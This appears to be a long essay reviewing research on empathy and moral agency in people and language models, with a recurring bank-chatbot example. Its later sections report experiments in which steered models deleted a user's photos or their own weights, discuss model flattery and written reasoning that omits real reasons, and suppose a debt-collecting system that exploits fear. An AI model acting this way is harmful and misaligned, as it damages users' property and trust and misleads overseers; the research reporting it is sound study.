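Some autistic writers think the debate starts from a prejudice. Critical Neurodiversity's *Do Neurotypicals Have Intact Moral Agency?*, an essay by an autistic author, criticises philosophers who conclude that autistic people are not full moral agents because they supposedly lack empathy. One of these philosophers, Deborah Barnbaum, excluded autistic people from the moral community.

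The essay draws on the autistic sociologist Damian Milton, who describes a "double empathy problem". When an autistic and a non-autistic person misunderstand each other, observers tend to blame the autistic one, although neither has understood the other. The essay cites studies suggesting that autistic people get on better with each other than non-autistic people do with them. A test that uses photographs only of non-autistic people's faces can't show whether the misunderstanding is mutual.

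On this view, autistic people don't lack empathy, so they are not evidence that morality can exist without it. The author adds that if misunderstanding limits anyone's moral agency, it limits non-autistic people just as much in their dealings with autistic people, and probably more, since they seldom have to think about autistic people's needs.

Kennett could accept much of this. She is defending autistic people's moral agency, and *Fine Cuts of Moral Agency* likewise starts from the evidence that many of them understand morality and are rightly held responsible for what they do. But her argument against Hume depends on their lacking empathy. If they instead mostly lack practice with people unlike themselves, the argument loses its main example and shows only that people sometimes work out by reasoning what they would otherwise have sensed, as almost everyone does when visiting a country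 with unfamiliar manners.

### Patients whose feelings changed

Brain damage can change a person's emotions without affecting her intelligence, so it offers a cleaner comparison in one respect. Researchers have focused on damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead that helps people use emotion in decisions.

In 2007, Michael Koenigs and colleagues reported on six patients with damage to this area. The patients gave ordinary answers to most moral questions, and like everyone else they rejected killing someone for selfish reasons. But they were much more willing than other people to say that one should commit a horrible act to save more lives, such as pushing the man off the footbridge or smothering a crying baby so that soldiers won't find a group in hiding.

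Patil and Silani list several later studies of patients with frontal damage that found the same. One of these studies also recorded weaker bodily reactions to such dilemmas. They point out that people can answer "push him" either because they have reasoned carefully about the number of lives or because pushing doesn't bother them much. The patients' answer therefore doesn't show that they cared more about the five people.

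The result is also uncomfortable for Kantians. Kant's humanity formula forbids using the man on the bridge merely as a means, and he thought reason alone supports it. Yet when emotion weakens, people seem to abandon this limit first. Kant could answer that he was explaining why the act is wrong, not what stops people from doing it. Still, people seem to rely on emotion to keep this limit, which is another reason to write such limits into a logic-driven system as rules.

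An earlier patient shows that a person can judge well and still act badly. In 1985, Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a man, known as EVR, who had lost much of this area when surgeons removed a tumour. He remained highly intelligent and could still reason well about moral and social problems. But he repeatedly made disastrous decisions in his own life, and lost his job, his savings and two marriages.

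The age at which the damage happens also appears to matter. Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues reported in 2014 that people who had suffered such damage in childhood were more willing to endorse breaking moral rules or hurting others for their own benefit. Patients injured as adults rejected such acts, as other people do. There are few patients of either kind, but the contrast suggests that emotion may be more important for learning to take others' interests seriously than for continuing to do so. Hume and Semler could both be partly right if people need feeling to acquire moral concern but can then keep their judgement without it.

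### When empathy makes people unfair

In 1995, the psychologist Daniel Batson and colleagues studied what empathy does by giving people more of it. Participants heard an interview with Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old with a fatal illness, who was on a charity's waiting list for help that would make her life more comfortable. They didn't know that Sheri and the charity were invented. They could move her to the top of the list, ahead of children who had waited longer, needed the help more or had less time to live.

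Batson asked some participants to listen objectively to an interview with Sheri, a seriously ill child on a waiting list for help, and others to imagine how she felt. About a third of the objective listeners moved her up the list, and nearly three quarters of those who imagined her feelings did. In a companion experiment, participants who favoured the person they felt for agreed with everyone else that doing so was less fair, so empathy led them to act against their own moral judgement.

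In *Against Empathy* (2016), the psychologist Paul Bloom uses findings like this to argue against relying on empathy in moral decisions. He compares empathy to a spotlight that shows one sufferer vividly and leaves everyone else in the dark. People point it at those who are near, attractive or like themselves. Empathy also doesn't increase in proportion to the number of victims, since nobody feels a thousand times worse for a thousand victims than for one. Bloom recommends "rational compassion", which means wanting people to be well and reasoning about how to achieve it, without feeling what they feel.

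The philosopher Jesse Prinz argued in an earlier essay, also called "Against Empathy" (2011), that people don't need empathy to make moral judgements. They can condemn tax evasion without picturing a victim, and someone who is robbed can know it was wrong without empathising with anyone. But Prinz thinks moral judgements rest on other feelings, such as anger and guilt, so his argument doesn't support the idea that a machine without feelings could make them.

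Batson's experiment also supports Bloom less than it first appears to. Batson measured empathy by asking participants how sympathetic, compassionate and tender they felt, which is closer to measuring empathic concern than to measuring whether they shared Sheri's pain. Empathic concern is much like the compassion that Bloom recommends. The problem seems to come from caring about one person in particular, whether or not one shares her feelings.

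Driver gives Hume's reply that people can correct for such bias by taking the general point of view. This is a good account of how people ought to use empathy, but Batson's participants saw that favouritism was unfair, and many still favoured someone. For the correction to affect what people do, they need either a separate motive to make it or a rule that removes their discretion.

A logic-driven system could supply the rule, which would leave Sheri where she was on the list and the children above her better off. However, the list was fair only because somebody had considered how ill each child was and how long each had waited. Empathy is a poor way to choose between people, but it can be a good way to find missing information. If the charity had forgotten to record that one child was in constant pain, the objective listeners would have followed the faulty list, while someone who imagined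 how that child felt might have noticed the mistake.

### Why the findings may not carry over to machines

Nobody in these studies lacks feeling altogether. Autistic people often have very strong emotions, people with alexithymia have emotions they can't name, and Batson's objective listeners were ordinary students. Even psychopathic people find physical pain unpleasant, as Cardinale and Marsh note. In each case, the feelings people still had may have made up for a capacity they lacked.

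The participants also grew up among people who fed them, comforted them and told them off, and they learned early that other people could help or hurt them. Grandin built her library of human behaviour as a person who could be lonely or embarrassed herself, and who had reasons to want to understand people. A machine might acquire a larger library without these experiences or motives. Whether it could then learn to give people's interests weight depends on how it learns, and the study of childhood brain damage suggests that feeling may matter most during learning.

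The discouraging findings don't transfer easily to machines either. Psychopathic people do harm partly because they want money, status or excitement and have little to restrain them. A machine that lacked empathy might also lack these wants, and then it would have much less reason to exploit anyone. It would be more like a psychopathic person if its owners gave it a goal it could advance by making people suffer, such as collecting as much as possible from debtors who pay when afraid.

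Tests designed for people can also mislead when applied to an artificial system. When a person says that it is wrong to frighten someone, listeners can usually assume that she is also somewhat reluctant to do it, because people normally develop the judgement and the reluctance together. Studies of psychopathy show that a person can sometimes have one without the other. Engineers can build a system that produces the judgement without giving it any reluctance, so its answers alone are weaker evidence of how it will behave than a person's would be.

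## What experiments on language models show

The people in these studies all had bodies, childhoods and feelings of some kind, whereas language models have no bodies or childhoods, and nobody has established that they feel anything. Language models are not strictly logic-driven systems, but if one can do something that regard for people requires, then doing it doesn't require having lived a human life.

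With a model, unlike a person, experimenters can also run the same conversation hundreds of times and change a single word, or keep the words the same and change something inside the model.

### Keeping track of what other people believe

Psychologists often test perspective-taking with false-belief tasks. In one, a child hears that Maxi leaves his chocolate in the blue cupboard and that someone moves it to the green one while he is out. To work out where Maxi will look, the child has to keep his belief separate from what she knows. Researchers call this ability theory of mind.

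*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes mixed early results on language models. Michal Kosinski gave GPT-4 forty newly written tasks, and it solved about as many as six-year-olds do. Tomer Ullman found that the older GPT-3.5 failed such tasks after small changes to their stories. In one story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and wrongly believes that it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so that anyone could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still answered as if the person were mistaken.

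Newer models do much better. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested Claude, GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini, all of which work through a problem in writing before they answer. It also tested Claude with this step switched off. A model got full marks only if both its answer and its explanation were right. Scores on the classic tasks were almost perfect, but this proves little because the tasks were probably in the training data. The researchers therefore wrote 14 new items using Ullman's kinds of changes. Claude got full marks on ten of them with reasoning and on four without it.

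Only GPT-5 scored any points on the other four items. In one, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves for school, and Lin moves the flower to a suitcase while he is out. In its reasoning, Claude treated this as a classic false-belief task and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. But Adu would presumably see the flower on the suitcase when he walks in. De Haan and colleagues think the change is obvious only to someone who pictures the room.

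A bank's system could make a similar mistake about the woman. If most customers who stop answering letters are avoiding payment, a model might classify her as doing the same and fail to account for the one detail that makes her case different.

There is some evidence that models represent people's beliefs and don't merely match patterns of words. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Zhu and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of two small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, while the models processed false-belief stories. The classifiers could separately recover what the character believed and what was true. A system has to distinguish the two to give weight to a person's point of view.

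### Reading emotions

Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave six models five tests that psychologists use on people. In one question, a colleague tells you in tears that he has lost his job and that you will take over his projects. You have a meeting in ten minutes. The five possible answers include listening until he is calmer, at the risk of being late, and bringing him along to plan the handover. The models, which included ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3, got 81 per cent right on average, compared with 56 per cent for the people who took the tests when psychologists first validated them.

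The questions for some of these tests are public, so the models may have been trained on them. But ChatGPT-4 wrote new questions with answers, and 467 people found these about as hard as the originals. It could hardly have done that by repeating memorized answers.

Models do worse when the emotional situation is described less neatly. In *PerSo* (2026), which uses realistic persuasion scenarios, they chose the right emotion from four options 20.5 to 59 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Most of them identified the person's intention 60 to 80.5 per cent of the time. The human annotators also agreed least about emotions, so some of the emotion questions may not have a clear answer.

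Models are even worse at identifying hidden feelings. In *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, on 480 items in Chinese and English. No model identified more than 39 per cent of hidden emotions in English. In one case, a senior employee dismisses a younger colleague's proposal as immature, and the colleague replies, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" Most models labelled the colleague's emotion as hurt, but the colleague was hiding annoyance.

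The models also had to judge how serious a psychological crisis was. GPT-5 was right 64 per cent of the time in English, and GLM-4.5 only 34 per cent in Chinese. Most models tended to overestimate the danger when the signals conflicted, for instance when a user complained of stress at work but was looking forward to a holiday. Overestimating the danger is the safer mistake for a woman in crisis treatment, unless it happens so often that the bank's staff start ignoring the warnings.

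### Understanding someone in order to beat them

None of these tests requires a model to wish anyone well. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) examines a similar ability in games where the aim is to win. In one, the player is an employee who decides each round whether to work or shirk, while an employer decides whether to inspect. A player who can predict the employer's next move, and how her own moves will affect it, can shirk when the employer doesn't inspect.

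The employer was a computer program that adapted to the player. GPT-5 did about as well as the 67 people who played. GPT-4.1 did much worse, but caught up when prompted to predict the employer's choice before making its own. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 adapted its strategy to its opponent's sophistication and did better than people.

Current models are fairly good at taking other people's perspectives, with some odd gaps. But the same skill that lets a system recognise that someone is frightened could also help it choose the words that would frighten them most.

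### Duties without the word "must"

Leading models can list most of the considerations that people list when asked what matters in a moral case. Noticing a duty that nobody has pointed out is a different task. In *Deontological Keyword Bias*, Park, Lee and Choi (2025) examined whether models respond to the situation or to words such as "must", "should" and "ought to".

In one experiment, researchers asked language models whether sentences expressed an obligation, using 445 that described a duty and 445 everyday sentences that did not. They then added a word expressing obligation and asked again. For the everyday sentences, GPT-4o's share of yes answers rose from 2 to 98 per cent, and Llama 3.1 70B's rose from 1 to 86 per cent. Adding "must not" had much the same effect.

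People also respond to these words, but less strongly than GPT-4o. On a scale from 0 (no obligation) to 5 (clear obligation), people's average rating of everyday sentences rose from 1.90 to 3.33 when one of them appeared, while GPT-4o's rose from 0.10 to 4.90. When sentences described duties without using one, people gave an average rating of 3.11 and GPT-4o gave 0.30.

That last figure is the most relevant to the woman. She might tell the bank, "I send Dad a hundred pounds a month because he can't manage without it." This describes a duty without using any of these words, so a model that relies on them would fail to detect it. The model might also misclassify "You must call us today" in a letter from the bank as a real obligation.

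However, Park and colleagues mainly asked the models whether a sentence was "deontic", a technical term for language about duties. "You must take an umbrella" is deontic, although nobody has a moral duty to carry one, so the models may have been answering a question about language. The same pattern appeared when the researchers asked whether the sentence was an obligation, but the models could have taken that as a question about language too. The bias also shrank when the models were given a few worked examples with reasons, and the models tested are now old.

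*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) reports more encouraging results. When researchers changed moral cases in ways that should make no difference, the models still picked out largely the same relevant features. Both sets of results can be true, because a model might reliably mention that the father depends on the money yet fail to classify helping him as something his daughter owes him.

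### When a model contradicts itself

Someone who acts on a moral principle should apply it in the same way when the question changes slightly. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) tested whether language models stay consistent in this way within a single moral theory, such as utilitarianism or an ethics of duty, rather than comparing one theory with another. They used three fairly small models, Mistral 7B, GPT-OSS-20B and Llama 3.1 8B.

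For each scenario and theory, the researchers asked the model three differently framed questions. They translated the answers into logical statements, with help from Google's Gemini and human annotators, and checked each pair of answers for contradictions. The share of contradictory pairs ranged from almost none to 78 per cent, depending on the theory and the scenario.

If a chatbot told the woman on Monday that family duties come before debts, and the reverse on Tuesday, it would be hard to believe either answer came from a principle. But some of the contradictions may be less serious than they look. The three questions raised slightly different moral tensions, so the right answers may have differed too. A mistake in translating an answer into logic could also create a contradiction. A model that listed both of the woman's duties would seem to contradict itself in standard deontic logic,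 although the logic of van Fraassen and Horty would allow it. People's answers would surely contain some contradictions too.

These experiments are better evidence of whether models detect morally relevant facts than of whether they treat those facts as reasons. To find out what a verdict depends on, researchers would have to change the morally relevant facts, keep the wording as similar as possible, and see whether the verdict changed. Park and colleagues did the reverse, changing the wording and keeping the facts. Reading a model's written reasoning helps only somewhat, because models don't always include their real reasons in it, as de Haan and colleagues note.

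### Changing a model from the inside

Researchers can also examine the internal states that produce a model's answers. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, which it revises in a series of steps called layers. To find how it represents pain, for example, researchers run it on sentences about pain and on similar sentences about something else. They average the numbers for each group and subtract one average from the other to get what is called a direction. They can then measure how far a new piece of text moves the model along this direction. They can also add the direction to the model's numbers, which is called steering, and observe how the model behaves.

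In *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action*, Cadile (2025) looked for a direction corresponding to the willingness to interrupt a task to help someone, even if the task suffers. This willingness resembles caring in the sense defined by its role. In three small models, Cadile found directions that separated helpful from task-focused text almost perfectly.

In one scenario, Qwen 2.5 7B had to collect coins while someone nearby was being harassed. When Cadile steered the model away from empathy, it mentioned the harassment but kept collecting coins. When he steered it towards empathy, it stopped to help. Across all the scenarios, steering this model had the intended effect about 65 per cent of the time.

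But in Phi-3-mini, another of the models, every reply Cadile scored fell on the unempathetic side, and the kind replies were only less unempathetic than the others. Cadile suspects that the direction measures a lack of focus on the task, not empathy. Losing focus on a task could also lead a model to respond to someone in distress.

### Injected pain and the user's photographs

In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) collected sentences about physical pain, grief, humiliation, repeated failure and being forced to act against one's values. They compared these with sentences about fear, anger, bad news, harmless bodily sensations and neutral events. They found a direction that separated the pain sentences from the others in all 25 models they examined.

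They then gave a model two buttons, told it what each did, and had it press one. The table shows how often Qwen 2.5 32B chose the harmful or dishonest option in five such choices, without steering and with steering of equal strength along different directions. Deleting every copy of a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, destroys the model.

| Harmful or dishonest option | Alternative | Pain | Sadness | Fear | Random direction | No steering |
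|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the user's photos | Nothing happens | 75% | 59% | 3% | 13% | 0% |
| Deleting the user's photos | A lamp turns on | 83% | 10% | 7% | 8% | 0% |
| Deleting its own weights | Nothing happens | 75% | 58% | 9% | 21% | 5% |
| Deleting its own weights | A lamp turns on | 88% | 36% | 15% | 15% | 1% |
| Agreeing with a user's false claim | Correcting the claim | 3% | 13% | 15% | 11% | 0% |

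Some buttons would relieve the model's pain but hurt somebody else. The promise of relief had little effect on its choices, contrary to what one might expect of a creature in pain. It chose a button that would relieve its pain and delete the photos 55 per cent of the time, less often than it chose one that only deleted them. When relief had no downside, steering along the pain direction reduced how often the model chose it from 86 to 56 per cent.

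The model deleted its own weights as often as the user's photos, so it was not protecting itself at anyone's expense. The injected pattern seems to have weakened whatever normally keeps the model from choosing to harm anyone, itself included. The model answered factual questions as accurately as before, so the pattern had not made it generally confused.

Tagliabue and colleagues also asked the model which button would be better to press and which would be worse. Without steering, it always called the harmless button better and the harmful one worse. With steering, it gave the harmful button as the answer to both questions on 52 per cent of prompts. The steering may have drawn it towards whichever description was more terrible, so we can't conclude that it wanted to do harm.

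They suggest a comparison with animals that stop trying to escape after pain they can't avoid. This fits how steered models completed the words "I feel", which was mostly about being worthless or a failure, but it is still a guess. The effect was also fragile. At half the steering strength, most choices stayed close to normal, and at one and a half times the strength, they depended on which button came first. In 560 trials where users insulted or belittled an unsteered model, it never chose the button that only deleted the photos.

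An unsteered model that almost never picks the harmful button behaves rightly in these cases, but a change unrelated to the user's interests can undo this. A person's decency can also fail under drugs, exhaustion or brain damage, so the failure doesn't prove that the model had no regard to begin with. It does show that the model's good behaviour depends on a particular internal state, which a bank couldn't check by reading the model's replies.

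### Whether a user's pain registers as pain

If models had something like affective empathy, a user's pain should put them in a state like the one they are in when they are mistreated themselves. Tagliabue and colleagues tested all 25 models on 420 short conversations. Readings along the pain direction rose when users insulted, rejected or manipulated the model, and fell below their level in neutral conversations when users described their own suffering. They were lowest when users described a broken arm or a kidney stone. Readings along the fear and negative-emotion directions, by contrast, rose more for the user's troubles than for the model's.

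This looks like recognising distress without sharing it, which can also move people to help. But the comparison wasn't quite fair, because the harm to the model was mostly hostility, while the users had griefs and illnesses. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) used the same twenty insults and threats and varied only whether the target was the assistant, a co-worker or the user. In some early and middle layers, the pain direction rose most when the assistant was the target, but in the late layers it rose more when the target was someone else.

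The pain direction partly reflects the topic of pain, whoever has it. It therefore isn't simply about harm to the model, and a higher reading for the user doesn't mean that the model shares her pain.

### Why asking the model doesn't help

A model's answers about its own feelings are weak evidence either way about whether it feels anything for someone, because training can easily change them. Before the button experiment, Qwen 2.5 32B denied having feelings in all eight replies to questions about its own state. After training on 1,684 example pairs meant to remove such denials, it made none in eight replies.

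Ferrara tested reports more directly by adding the pain direction to three models during a neutral task, then asking whether anything had changed. The possible answers were pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional push and nothing. Qwen 2.5 32B never named pain in 2,880 trials. Yet a simple classifier could distinguish injected pain from injected sadness using the model's internal activity, with at least 98 per cent accuracy. The injected state also affected the same model's behaviour. When offered the photos or a desk lamp, the model deleted the photos in at least 80 per cent of trials. After some training, models could report the injected state correctly on every new task.

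A person who tells the woman "I'm worried about you" can usually tell whether that is true. A chatbot might produce the same sentence without any corresponding internal state, or have an internal state that affects its decisions and never mention it.

### A bad place, whoever visits it

In another experiment, models did try to get away from a bad state. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) had models write about two places with meaningless names such as "Zone K7", and steered them towards a good or bad state for only one of the places. The researchers then switched the steering off and asked each model which zone it would continue in. Models tended to choose a zone they had processed in a good state and avoid one they had processed in a bad state.

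The steering had also changed what the models wrote, so they might just have been reacting to gloomy descriptions. To rule this out, Berg and Kaiser had models write all the descriptions without steering, then ran the same text through the model again and steered only the parts about one zone. Although the steering no longer changed the text, it still shifted the choice, and stronger steering shifted it further. The effect was robust in five of the seven models. One model, OLMo 2 32B, also regularly removed a bad state when it had a tool for doing so, and did this more often than it removed random disturbances.

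This resembles both functional valence and Hume's calm passions. In OLMo 2 32B, the hidden state had little influence on choice until the model was trained on pairs of answers in which one was marked as better. The influence therefore seems to come from training, in the way that much human motivation comes from evolution and upbringing.

It is less clear that the state belongs to the model. The hidden state affected the model's choice about as much when the text described another person's visit, and it also affected the model's predictions of what someone who had never been to either zone would choose. Berg and Kaiser conclude that the model treats the state as a fact about the place that anyone making the choice could use.

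This is promising in one way, because a system that avoided only what was bad for itself would be of little use to the woman. If something marked "bad" counts against an option no matter whom it affects, her distress could count against sending another letter. But the experiment involved imaginary places and nobody in it needed anything, and a system can avoid bad places without giving any weight to the people in them.

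### Acting on what a model has understood

*Agentic Large Language Models* notes that models that correctly predict what someone thinks don't always act accordingly. It calls predicting another's mental state in words "literal theory of mind" and behaving in line with that prediction "functional theory of mind."

Lv and colleagues found a similar gap between recognising emotions and replying well in conversations with people in distress. GPT-5 ranked second of nine models at recognising and reasoning about emotions. But when they compared the models' replies in pairs, GPT-5 came last in Chinese and eighth in English. In one conversation, a woman had prepared an anniversary dinner, and her husband came home late without a gift, although he had remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife. GPT-5's reply briefly acknowledged her feelings, then moved on to communication techniques and a list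 of options. The reply from the Chinese model Doubao included a question about what it had been like to force a smile through dinner.

Most people would find Doubao's question more caring, but it may not have helped the woman more. The rankings combined several qualities. In English, GPT-5 came last for natural expression but second for helping people manage their emotions, so it lost points partly for style. Kimi K2 came first overall in English, yet it judged the seriousness of crises correctly only about half the time. A model that sounds attentive but misjudges a crisis may be more dangerous than one that sounds impersonal, because the person will be more inclined to rely on it.

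Flattery is a better test of whether a model acts on someone's interests, because what pleases the person then differs from what helps them. Training encourages models to flatter because it relies partly on people's ratings, and people like to be agreed with. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it flatter users too much.

A small test in the button experiment let Qwen 2.5 32B either agree with a user's false claim or correct it. Without steering, it always corrected the claim. When steered with the pain direction, it agreed only 3 per cent of the time, although the same steering made it delete the user's photos in most trials. This suggests that avoiding flattery and avoiding harm depend on partly different things in the model, whereas we might expect someone who cared about the user to do both for the same reason.

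The test was also easier than real life, because pressing one of the buttons plainly meant agreeing with something false. Suppose the woman tells a chatbot she has decided to stop the payments and adds, "Dad will be fine, won't he?" The chatbot has no false statement to correct. It can reassure her, which she would probably rate highly, or ask whether her father has any other income, which she may not want to think about tonight.

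If the model asked, that would be some evidence that it gave weight to her interests and her father's, but a rule against easy reassurance would produce the same question. Researchers would have to vary the case to tell the difference. The question would have little point if her father had a good pension, and repeating it might be unkind if she had already asked him and was now exhausted. A model that adjusted to each of these differences without prompting, and kept doing so when reassurance would earn it better ratings, would be responding to much of what matters to her. It would then have a good claim to care about her in the sense defined by its role, though the experiment would not show whether it felt anything.

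## What people on the receiving end report

The woman sees only what the bank's chatbot writes to her and what happens to her account. She cannot rerun the conversation to find out what the chatbot's answers depend on. Psychologists have studied how people react to what chatbots write, and official inquiries in Australia and the Netherlands have examined what happened when governments applied a harsh rule to very large numbers of people.

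### Replies that people find more compassionate

People usually rate a chatbot's consoling words above a human's. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, ran four experiments with 556 people. Participants read short accounts of good and bad experiences, each with one reply from ChatGPT and one from a person. In the first experiment, the human replies came from people whom the researchers had picked for writing compassionately, and nobody knew which reply was which. ChatGPT's replies averaged 4.08 on a five-point scale of compassion and the human ones 3.50, an effect size of 0.73. (An effect size compares a difference with how much scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.)

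The third experiment compared ChatGPT's replies with those of volunteers at a Toronto crisis line, and readers again rated ChatGPT's higher. The gap was 0.83 of a point when readers didn't know who had written each reply and 0.38 when they did. Readers preferred ChatGPT's reply 74 per cent of the time without labels and 62 per cent of the time with them.

These readers were not the people in trouble, and crisis-line volunteers train to talk on the phone, not to write. But people react in much the same way to replies meant for them. In *Empathy on Demand* (2026), which dealt with verbal harassment, participants felt more heard after reading a language model's reply than a human expert's (effect size 0.82). They also felt more able to cope.

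*Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* describes a comparison in which doctors did even worse. It used 195 questions that patients had posted on an online forum. Clinicians who didn't know who had written each answer judged 45.1 per cent of ChatGPT's answers empathetic, but only 4.6 per cent of the doctors'. A doctor who answers a stranger's question between appointments may have plenty of regard for him but no time to show it, so these ratings measure little beyond the text of the answers.

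Language models' supportive replies are rather uniform. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, sorted the phrases in thousands of supportive replies into ten tactics, such as paraphrasing, validating feelings and giving advice. A single template fitted 83 to 90 per cent of the language models' replies in their first sample. In this template, the reply restates what the person said, tells her that her feelings make sense, then gives advice or information, and often repeats the sequence. Human replies varied much more. The three models in that sample asked a question in about 1, 6 and 11 per cent of their replies.

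The shortage of questions matters more for regard than the repetition. Most people say similar things at funerals, and mourners don't conclude that nobody cares. But a reply that tells the woman it makes sense to feel torn, without asking what she is torn about, could be sent to any customer, and it doesn't prompt her to mention that her father depends on her. However, the researchers asked for a single reply of about 150 words, and a chatbot may ask more questions in a real conversation.

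### The same words under another name

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes nine studies in which 6,282 participants shared an emotional experience and received a reply written by an AI. The studies kept the wording constant and varied only who participants believed had written it. Those who believed it came from another person found the reply more empathic and supportive, and had more positive feelings after reading it, than those who knew it came from an AI.

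The effect was modest. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, gives the original effect size as 0.34 for empathy and 0.43 for a sense of shared warmth and trust. Zhao repeated the study with a newer model and 272 people and found a slightly larger effect on empathy (0.47). Both groups still rated the replies highly.

In *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, people rated a reply that mostly showed understanding of their feelings almost the same whether they thought a human or an AI had written it. They rated a reply that emphasised shared feeling or concern higher if they thought a human had written it. They seem to accept that a machine can take their perspective, but not that it feels with them or wants to help them. Many participants also chose to wait for a human rather than get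 an immediate answer from an AI. Some waited just to have a person read what they had written, without any reply.

In interviews for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), almost all participants called the chatbots' empathy programmed, and most said the main difference from human empathy was in sharing feelings and caring. One said that you get to "fake yourself into believing" in the empathy because that is more comforting. Among the users of another chatbot quoted in *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal*, one found the mimicry of empathy annoying, while another knew it was a bot and still felt that it was trying to understand.

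A follow-up by Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, suggests that the penalty for the label isn't universal. Participants rated advice to a friend whose relationship might be ending. In the first experiment, with 641 people, the label made no reliable difference, though the researchers had to exclude nearly a third of the original participants for failing to remember their instructions. In the second, with 500 people, the label appeared on every page, and advice labelled as AI-written scored lower for quality and shared feeling, but not reliably lower for understanding or the wish to help. Unlike Rubin's participants, these people were judging advice about somebody else's troubles, which may have made them care less about who wrote it.

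The people who preferred the human label reacted to the same thing as the patient in Stocker's example, who enjoyed the visit until he learned why his friend had come. In both cases, only their beliefs about the giver changed, not what they received. Their disappointment shows that people want regard as well as kind words. It can't show that the regard was missing, because people would have reacted the same way to a false label, and in Rubin's studies many did.

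### What people choose, and what helps them

In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let participants choose whether each reply came from a human or an AI, and truthfully told them the source. Across four studies, participants chose a human between 57 and 62 per cent of the time, but they rated the AI replies as more empathetic and thought more effort had gone into them.

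In the fourth study, the most realistic, 148 people described six situations from their own lives and chose who should respond to each. Most of them then received one reply from each source. The AI's lead shrank to about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. The two replies also dealt with different situations, and participants may have saved the ones that mattered most for a human, where any stranger's reply was more likely to fall short. The human replies came from strangers, so the study didn't compare a chatbot with a friend.

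Ratings taken just after someone reads a message are also weak evidence of whether it helped. In a study reported in UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), 296 first-year students spent two weeks texting another student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing a sentence a day in a journal. The chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners did, and students were in a less negative mood after using it than after journaling. But only those who texted another student became less lonely. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, suggests that they benefited from having someone to support in return.

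A much larger experiment found that chatbots made things slightly worse. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a working paper on 12,365 French adults, half of whom had personal conversations with chatbots for 28 days. The chatbot users enjoyed the conversations, but by the end they were lonelier and less satisfied with their lives than the others, and they ate more meals alone. One of the researchers guesses that talking to an AI may sometimes prolong brooding and make people less inclined to call someone. The results might differ for people with no one to call. A New York programme reported less loneliness among nearly 1,000 older adults who used a chatbot, and UBC notes that students have far more company available than many old people.

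Regard for a person is regard for their interests, and a pleasant conversation serves only some of those. If a woman spends her evenings telling a chatbot about her father and never calls him, she may give the chatbot top marks and still be worse off. A friend would eventually ask whether she had spoken to him.

### How much mind people see in machines

People might resent the AI label because they think the machine feels nothing. A survey by Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, suggests that this is what most of them think. It asked 975 American adults to rate 14 AI systems and 12 other things, including a rock, an ant, a corporation and an adult human. There were four scales from 0 to 100:

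- agency, or how far the thing can plan and control itself
- experience, or how far it can feel pleasure and pain
- moral agency, or how wrong it would be for it to harm someone and how far it would deserve to be held responsible
- moral patiency, or how wrong it would be to harm it and how much moral concern it deserves

The AI systems received very low ratings for experience. ChatGPT's rating was not significantly different from a rock's, and even the highest-rated AI, a robot puppy called Jennie that comforts people, averaged 16.87, well below an ant. Ratings for moral agency were much higher. A Tesla with Full Self-Driving software averaged 54.58, about the same as a chimpanzee, and ChatGPT's rating was close to a cat's. Wysa, a chatbot for mental health support, was among the highest-rated AI systems for moral agency.

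Ordinary people seem willing to hold something partly responsible even if they think it feels almost nothing, which is closer to Semler's view of moral agency than to Véliz's. But someone who says it would be very wrong for a car to hit a person may mean only that it would be terrible if it happened. People who attributed more experience to an AI also tended to attribute more moral agency to it, so feeling was still relevant to their judgments.

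Ladak and colleagues worry that people will blame the machine instead of the company that built it. The ratings are somewhat reassuring, since a corporation scored higher for moral agency than any of the AI systems. A woman whose bank blamed its chatbot for a cruel message would probably still blame the bank.

### Whether appearances are enough

*AI-Generated Empathy* (Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2026) reviews the experiments and finds three recurring results: people rate AI replies as more empathic than human ones, rate them lower when they think an AI wrote them, and still prefer human empathy. Its authors include Michael Inzlicht, who defends empathic AI, and Anat Perry, who has argued that AI can never convey the essence of human empathy, so their dispute is mostly about what these results mean.

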